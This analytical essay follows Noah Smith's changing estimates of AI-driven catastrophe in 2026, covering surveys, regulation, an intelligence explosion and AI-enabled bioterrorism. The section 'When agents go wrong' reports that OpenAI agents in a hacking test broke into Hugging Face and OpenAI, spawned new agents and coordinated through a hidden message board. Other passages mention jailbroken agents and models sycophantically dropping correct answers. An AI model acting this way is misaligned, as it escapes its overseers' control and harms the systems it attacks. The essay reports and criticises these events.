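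He had not expected this middle stage to be so long. He told Shapira that he had never thought AI agents were impossible, but had imagined that their goals would come less from outside. He thought that as they became more powerful, they would start to go off course, and people would notice and restrict them. Instead, he saw coding agents steadily carry out long jobs that people gave them. In his view, that obedience makes a genie more dangerous than a god, because a god has little reason to kill people, while some humans want to. This is also why he finds it reassuring when an agent disobeys.

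The economist Chad Jones, who has written about the dangers of AI, told Smith something similar. Jones had once assumed that AI's very good and very bad effects would arrive together, but now thought the bad ones would come first.

Smith's second most likely scenario was that a genie could also cause a catastrophe by misunderstanding an order. He ranked an army of killer robots well behind viruses, and no longer thought nuclear war could end civilization. He guessed that all of today's warheads would kill no more than about 150 million people, and ruled out a nuclear winter. That is far too confident. Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in 2022 that soot from a war between the United States and Russia could cause a famine that killed more than five billion people. Other scientists dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, but the question hasn't been settled.

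The genie argument improves on Smith's earlier thinking because it does not require an AI to want anything. But the AI he fears is not quite "obedient", since companies train their models to refuse requests for biological weapons, and an AI that helps a terrorist is disobeying its maker. Smith's scenario therefore still depends on a failure of alignment, though a more ordinary one than an AI turning against humanity. He accepted that this matters, and told Shapira he would lower his estimate if someone showed him that agents are very hard to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards).

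### From one percent to ten

Shapira used the episode's title to announce a tenfold rise in Smith's estimate. Smith's earlier figure of 0.1 percent was for extinction, while the new ten percent is for extinction or the collapse of civilization, so the two figures don't show a hundredfold increase. The tenfold rise is in his estimate for collapse, which he would earlier have put at perhaps one percent. His estimate of the chance that a superintelligence would kill people on its own initiative had hardly changed.

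Smith gave no new figure for extinction alone. He expected a terrible pandemic to leave survivors, but did not know whether they could rebuild. When Shapira suggested a five percent chance of a collapse with no recovery, Smith replied that he could not give a useful number. His ten percent is therefore not strictly an estimate of existential risk, although he called it that later in the conversation. He also did not say what period it covered. If it covers the twenty years or so of AI development that he said he could now picture, it comes to about half a percent a year.

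Smith mentioned the Black Death and the smallpox that devastated Native Americans, but these examples do not establish how likely a collapse would be. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people, and European civilization survived. But Smith's imagined virus would kill 90 percent of those it infected.

Early in the interview, Shapira asked what Smith would have answered a year before. "Well, probably about ten percent, I think," he said, which suggested that his estimate had not changed. He then explained that he would have reached ten percent then if someone had told him what agents would soon be like. He also agreed with Shapira that he had focused so much on Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's scenarios that he had neglected others.

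These are two different reasons for the change. One is news about the world, and the other is that the old estimate left something out. Probability theory gives some help in telling them apart. If an estimate already takes every possibility into account, it should equal the average of the estimates that its owner expects to hold later. Someone who starts at one percent should then have at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching ten percent, since even if the estimate fell to zero in every other case, the average would be

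0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0% = 1%

So either Smith had received news that he should have thought quite unlikely, or his one percent was too low from the beginning. The second explanation fits better, because coding agents were already on sale in 2025 and clearly improving. People had also worried about AI and engineered viruses for years, and Smith himself had listed bioweapons in 2023.

### Where the ten percent came from

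Smith described two sources for the ten percent figure. One was a long round of questioning with the leading AI models, whose estimates started at about 1.5 percent. He raised one consideration after another to make them "more doomy," until their estimates reached ten percent and rose no further. When Shapira suggested that the models might be biased toward low answers, Smith agreed.

This is weak evidence. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that AI assistants often give up correct answers when a user challenges them, and Smith pushed the models only toward higher estimates. If he had spent as long arguing for lower ones, the models might have ended well below 1.5 percent, and he would have learned how much of the change came from his arguments and how much from his persistence.

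He then looked at forecasts by AI insiders and mentioned "that 2023 study," in which he saw estimates peak near zero and again near ten percent. He probably meant *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports a survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conducted in October 2023. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 researchers, about 15 percent, took part. Each person got one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species."

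| Question | Median | Mean | Gave 10 percent or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI advances cause this? | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Will people's inability to control advanced AI cause this? | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Will AI advances cause this within 100 years? | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

These results do not suggest two camps at zero and ten. The mean was above ten percent, which would be impossible if nearly everyone had answered close to one of those numbers, so many people must have given much higher answers. The median was exactly five percent on two of the questions, which suggests that a good number of people chose five. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, the middle half of the answers to the first question covered a range of 19 percentage points. People like round numbers, so there may well be small peaks at zero, five and ten without any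 deeper division among respondents.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did find two groups in a smaller survey of 111 AI experts. One saw AI as a controllable tool and the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent. But Field was describing beliefs that tend to go together, not peaks in the probabilities people gave. Smith's genie fits neither group, since it works alone like an agent but takes orders like a tool.

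A bigger problem with using the survey to support Smith's estimate is that the highest median was for the question about losing control of AI, which is close to the danger he still considers very unlikely. That question covers only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so its answers should have been lower than those to the first question. They were higher, which shows how much the wording matters. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. In its *FAQ* responding to criticisms of the survey, AI Impacts accepts that respondents may have had outcomes other than literal extinction in mind.

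Another part of the survey supports Smith more directly. Grace and colleagues asked about eleven worrying scenarios, and 73 percent of respondents thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. They did not ask whether respondents thought this was likely or only that it would be terrible if it happened. For comparison, they cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave a median estimate of 0.38 percent for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while AI experts gave 3 percent.

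Even if the two peaks were real, they would not make ten percent the best estimate. Someone who thought each group equally likely to be right would estimate about five percent. Smith chose the higher peak because "we at least better act as if the ten percenters are right." That is a sensible rule for deciding what precautions to take against a disaster, but it doesn't help estimate how likely the disaster is.

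## March to December 2026: warning the public, regulating AI and the intelligence explosion

In 2024 Smith had doubted that regulators could tell what would make AI safer. By early March 2026 he was worried enough about AI agents to write a post titled *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He wrote it during a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense.

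Anthropic had worked with the department since the Biden years, under a contract that limited what the military could do with its models. The company had moral objections to mass surveillance by AI and to autonomous drone swarms. The Trump administration stopped working with Anthropic, turned to OpenAI, and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk." If strictly enforced, that label could have cut the company off from Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. By the time Smith wrote, the two sides were talking again.

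### The state's monopoly on force

Smith took the government's side, although he disliked its conduct and considers Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, a friend. He relied on an argument by Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. Thompson argued that the department answers to an elected president, whereas nobody elected Amodei. Amodei had also compared AI to nuclear weapons, and Thompson replied that no state would let a private company dictate how it may use such weapons.

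Smith's reason was that a state must have a monopoly on the use of force, because a government that a private militia can defeat cannot enforce laws or protect anyone. Americans may own guns, but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working main guns. He argued that if only one company owned an obedient superintelligence, its chief executive would be "the Emperor of Earth," and if several companies did, their chief executives would be warlords. He thought Anthropic could either try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to it, and he recommended submitting.

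Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI policy in 2025, took the opposing view in an essay that Smith quoted at length. Ball agreed that private companies probably shouldn't set policy for the military. But he pointed out that the contract was legal and that the Trump administration had accepted its terms before changing its mind. He thought the rational response was to cancel the contract and explain why. Instead, the government had turned to a power reserved for companies controlled by foreign adversaries, such as Huawei. Ball thought this meant every American business had to accept the government's terms or be ruined, which would end private property as a principle.

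Smith's argument doesn't really answer Ball's. The monopoly on force explains why a state may forbid a company to keep a superweapon, but not why it may destroy a company over the terms of a sale when it can buy from a competitor instead, as it did here. Congress could also provide an alternative to rebellion and submission by writing laws for AI like those that determine who may buy the tanks and fighter jets private companies build. Smith's fear of an emperor also applies to presidents, since a president with an obedient superintelligence would no longer need the soldiers and officials who can now refuse an order.

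### Guns, tanks and cars

The rest of the post was about ordinary people. Because an agent can do harm itself, Smith now considered AI a weapon. Besides the engineered virus, he imagined cyberattacks that crash cars, industrial robots that attack people, and fake messages that tell military units they are under attack. The fake messages resemble the route to nuclear war that a reader had suggested to him in 2023.

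Smith did see a reason to treat agents more leniently than tanks. A driver can murder a crowd with a car, but we let people own cars because the economy depends on them, and agents could bring enormous gains too. Still, he suspected the real reason for the lack of rules was that nobody had yet used an agent to commit an atrocity, and he thought it extremely likely that somebody would.

Cars support his case better than he noticed, since governments license drivers and register vehicles without banning cars. But these controls work because police can find physical objects. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with suitable computers can then copy and run the model without permission. In March, Smith's imagined killer used a jailbroken version of Anthropic's coding agent. By August, the killer was using a jailbroken Chinese model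 some way behind the best, which a licensing system for American companies' customers would not cover.

### How to frighten a government

On March 26, in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026), Smith compared the AI companies to a door-to-door salesman selling a microwave oven that will leave your family unable to work and has a 2 to 25 percent chance of destroying the human race. The range came from company leaders: Altman once put the risk of extinction at about 2 percent, and Amodei has repeatedly given a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly."

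Smith believed that these fears were sincere. He thought the companies kept going mainly because they expected Elon Musk or the Chinese Communist Party to build a superintelligence if they did not, and partly because they hoped AI would make people immortal. He dismissed a voluntary pause as impossible to coordinate and could find only one precedent, a pause in risky bird flu research in the early 2010s. He missed a well-known one from 1974, when molecular biologists agreed to pause certain recombinant DNA experiments until they had worked out safety rules, which they did at Asilomar the following year.

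He advised the companies to talk about terrorists with AI agents, not superintelligence. As he had told Shapira in the episode released nine days earlier, he thinks governments take drastic action only against dangers like those they have already seen. Any chemist could have worked out how explosive fertilizer is, but the authorities paid little attention to who bought it until Timothy McVeigh bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. People had also warned for years that terrorists might fly planes into buildings, and nobody acted until September 11, 2001.

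By this reasoning, Yudkowsky has done harm. Smith said that Yudkowsky's work had "massively raised P(Doom)," because policymakers who hear about a machine god stop listening to anyone who worries about AI. He reported that people in Washington begin by asking him whether he is with "the Yudkowsky people." He insisted that the harm would be the same even if Yudkowsky were completely right, because the more clearly someone explains a danger that has no precedent, the less policymakers will do about it. Amodei makes a milder form of this complaint in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he blames some of the "least sensible voices" of 2023 and 2024 for a backlash against the whole subject.

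Shapira agreed that Yudkowsky's campaign would be a shame if superintelligence were not a real threat, but he thought it was one. He pointed out that some people in Washington support the message of Yudkowsky's institute, including some who won't yet say so in public. He also saw no path to good policy while nearly everyone he interviewed greatly underestimated the danger, and he found it odd to get passionate advice on shaping policy from someone with a much lower estimate than his. Smith answered that a ten percent risk was enough to justify drastic action, and that the gap between his ten percent and Shapira's fifty didn't change the direction policy should take. He would have said a couple of years earlier that people were about as scared as they should be, but he now thought they were not scared enough.

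Smith's strategy has a gap that Shapira did not pursue. A government that fears engineered viruses will screen DNA orders and inspect laboratories. Those are good measures, but they do very little to address the fear that a superintelligence will kill everyone by whatever means it chooses. Smith did propose that people who have learned to fear bioterrorism would then hear about superintelligence, but he gave no reason why the first fear should lead to the second.

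His history is also too simple. The United States banned most spray cans containing chlorofluorocarbons in 1978 because chemists had calculated that the gases would damage the ozone layer, seven years before anyone reported a hole in it. And sometimes even a disaster doesn't lead to effective regulation. Congress waited until 2007 to order a registration system for ammonium nitrate, the fertilizer McVeigh used (Smith called it potassium nitrate), and more than a decade later the Department of Homeland Security still hadn't implemented it.

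### When agents go wrong

Smith surprised Shapira by saying that news of agents going rogue lowers his estimate, and he gave two reasons. First, an agent that does not do exactly what its user wants may not obey a murderer, just as Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, did not follow procedure in 1983 when he judged an alarm about American missiles to be false. Second, according to the theory of warnings, a small failure alerts people before a big one comes, as Smith had already argued in 2023.

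In the second half of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, nobody had discovered until then that OpenAI's models had shared what amounted to a message board during months of training. OpenAI had told the agents to pursue a single goal and never give up. Smith wrote in *Roundup #87* (2026) that they started new agents, left messages for each other and hacked OpenAI too, and that none of them tried to warn people that this might be harmful. Anthropic and Meta then carried out internal reviews and reported similar escapes.

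Smith concluded that the Hugging Face agents had been "extremely obedient." He distinguished obedience (doing what people tell you) from benevolence (doing what is good for them) and argued that no AI can fully achieve both. He compared this to the distinction in economics between utility (what people want) and happiness (what they end up liking).

The comparison doesn't fit the case. Utility and happiness differ when people get what they wanted and regret it, but OpenAI never wanted its agents to attack another company. The agents were cheating on a test. They pursued the goal in their instructions but ignored limits that any employee would have taken for granted. That looks more like Smith's second scenario, in which a genie misunderstands its orders, than his main one, in which the genie is faithful.

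It also weakens his hope that unreliable agents will fail to do what malicious users want. Unlike Petrov, who departed from procedure to prevent a catastrophe, these agents broke rules to finish the job. An agent that does this might give a terrorist more help than he asked for.

Smith's other hope, that small failures would raise the alarm, held up much better. In a letter, some 1,337 AI company employees asked the US government to help pace AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the letter as a plea that followed "warning shots." Senator Bernie Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack when he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding a pause. OpenAI also slowed its development. But the warning came partly by luck, because nobody detected the message board until the agents attacked someone else. People also disagree about what the attack was a warning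 of. The computer scientist Cal Newport reads it as a sign of "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk."

### The September resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives." Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the post had more than 150 million views within two days. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than ten percent.

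The political response came within a week, and Smith summarized it in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026). Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI risk. Sanders was drafting a ban on superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for anyone working on it. Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and Musk, Altman and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis quickly agreed. President Trump resisted.

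According to Smith's theory, Coxon should have failed, because he warned about superintelligence without talking about terrorists first. Lichtenberg (2026) also noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's message wasn't new. Smith listed earlier researchers who had quit over similar fears, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. Smith did not know why Coxon's post spread so much further, but he wondered whether people were reacting to AI having recently solved a famous math problem, to the Hugging Face attack, or simply to how much smarter AI had become. In *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, Mok (2026) also put a "tsunami" of worries and incidents ahead of the resignation.

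Much the same message had drawn far less attention before, so something other than the message probably made the difference. The incidents are a good candidate, though chance also plays a large part in what spreads online. If the incidents were the cause, Smith was right that people respond to dangers that resemble something they have seen, but wrong about which warning would work. People had seen AI escape its developers' control, which made Yudkowsky's fear easier to believe without an argument about bioterrorism. In March, Smith had called Yudkowsky's record on policy "nil." Six months later a senator wanted to outlaw the technology that Yudkowsky wants to stop. Smith could fairly reply that he meant drastic action rather than attention, and in early December the ban and the slowdown were still proposals.

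The public had become more worried about AI. Smith (2026), in *Roundup #88*, cited polls in which majorities in both parties worried about existential risk from AI and thought AI was moving too fast. He could not remember such unity on any issue in his adult life. He also listed groups that stood in the way of a slowdown: the Trump administration, investors, libertarians, people who feared that China would take the lead, and progressives who had spent years telling themselves that AI didn't work.

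Those progressives help explain Smith's September 14 post, whose subtitle called for making first skeptics and then China "properly scared". The skeptics were already quarreling. Sanders considered AI dangerous, while his former communications director, David Sirota, belonged to what Smith called the "AI is fake" camp.

China is a harder case, because fear of AI can be a reason to build it faster. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, by Zhang (2026), translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu expected AI to match him at his own specialty within six months to a year, and he mourned this. He kept working because he thought other companies would get there even if he stopped, and because he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu does not speak for the Chinese government, but his reasoning mirrors what Smith had heard from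 American companies about China. Frightening people like Liu will not slow anyone down unless they also have some assurance that their rivals will stop.

### Whether an intelligence explosion matters

Amodei had given two reasons for wanting a slowdown: the Hugging Face attack and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human help. If each improvement makes the next come faster, the result could be a runaway process called an intelligence explosion. Amodei wanted to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up.

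By November 20, Smith doubted that the debate over whether an intelligence explosion was coming was the right one. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he first set out both sides. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, had argued on Smith's site that no explosion was near. He said that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that further progress would take exponentially more computing power and money, and that there was no sign of acceleration. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that progress had sped up, but that each step had cost more than the one before. Their model suggested that new ideas in AI research were getting harder to find.

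METR, on the other side, had studied Anthropic's internal data. It reported on November 5 that progress at the company had accelerated in late 2025, by Anthropic's own measure of its models' abilities. Faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Smith warned that outsiders had to take much of this on trust because the data were not public. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI research to follow the same path as mathematics, where AI had quickly overtaken people because it could practice thousands of times on problems with checkable answers.

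METR's finding counts against Naam's claim that nothing had accelerated. It doesn't refute the argument from diminishing returns, but that argument alone can't settle the question. Suppose AI does twice as much research per month each time its ability doubles, and each doubling requires r times as much research as the last. Then each doubling takes r/2 times as long as the one before.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | What follows |
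|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9 months | 6.75 months | Ever faster, with no limit to the doublings within 48 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | Ever slower |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but only the second rules out an explosion. In practice, shortages of chips and electricity would eventually stop the explosion in the first case, possibly at a very high level.

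Smith doubted the remedy because, if progress suddenly runs away, human alignment researchers will be left behind even if companies had slowed down earlier to give them time. This is a good objection to a delay followed by an explosion at full speed, but the pacing proposals are meant to slow the explosion itself. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, expected fully automated research to produce, at least once a day, a leap that had recently taken three to six months, and he wanted artificial "buffers" between the leaps. If a month had to pass before each leap, ten leaps would take ten months instead of ten days or less. People could learn a good deal about each model in that time if every company able to build one waited. Hammond wanted the companies to enforce such delays through a joint agreement, and Amodei's second essay on pacing sets out a five-part vision for legislation,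 according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #197*.

### Biosecurity and the case for more time

Smith worries most about AI-enabled bioterrorism, which does not require an intelligence explosion. On August 28, in *Here's how we're all going to die* (2026), he gave it "off the top of my head" about a 10 percent chance of bringing down civilization and about a 30 percent chance of causing "truly world-changing levels of destruction." His 10 percent estimate in March had covered everything that might go wrong with genies, but the August figure covers bioterrorism alone, so his total must now be at least 10 percent. He was fairly calm about most other AI risks, and he complained that prominent people in AI safety were trying to prevent superintelligence instead of working on the specific ways it might kill us.

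People often tell Smith that AI will design a vaccine in time. He replied that even if AI designed one in hours, distributing it would take far longer, as it did with Covid, and a virus that spread for weeks before causing symptoms would infect most people first. His reply assumes that nobody notices the virus while it spreads. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage before anyone falls ill, and doing so routinely in many more places would weaken this part of his scenario.

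On December 4, Smith and Naam (2026) returned to the subject in *AI biosecurity* and called it the most pressing issue facing our species. They acknowledged that some biologists disagree, but were not very reassured, because experts keep underestimating AI. In October the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it did so within weeks. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test in 2030, although it had already done so by April 2025.

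Those mistakes were about proofs and written tests, and the post concedes that biology is not math. OpenAI's report in November that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins is more relevant, since laboratory experiments confirmed the results. A working protein is still much simpler than a virus that spreads and kills. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist quoted in the post, accepts that any single design might well fail but worries about an attacker who can try many.

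Smith and Naam concluded that we have to prepare for what AI will be able to do by the time society has built its defenses. This is also an argument for pacing AI development, although they did not present it as one, because slower progress would leave attackers with weaker AI when the defenses are ready. Pacing would work only if it included the makers of freely downloadable models, since the teenager in Smith's example uses one from China.
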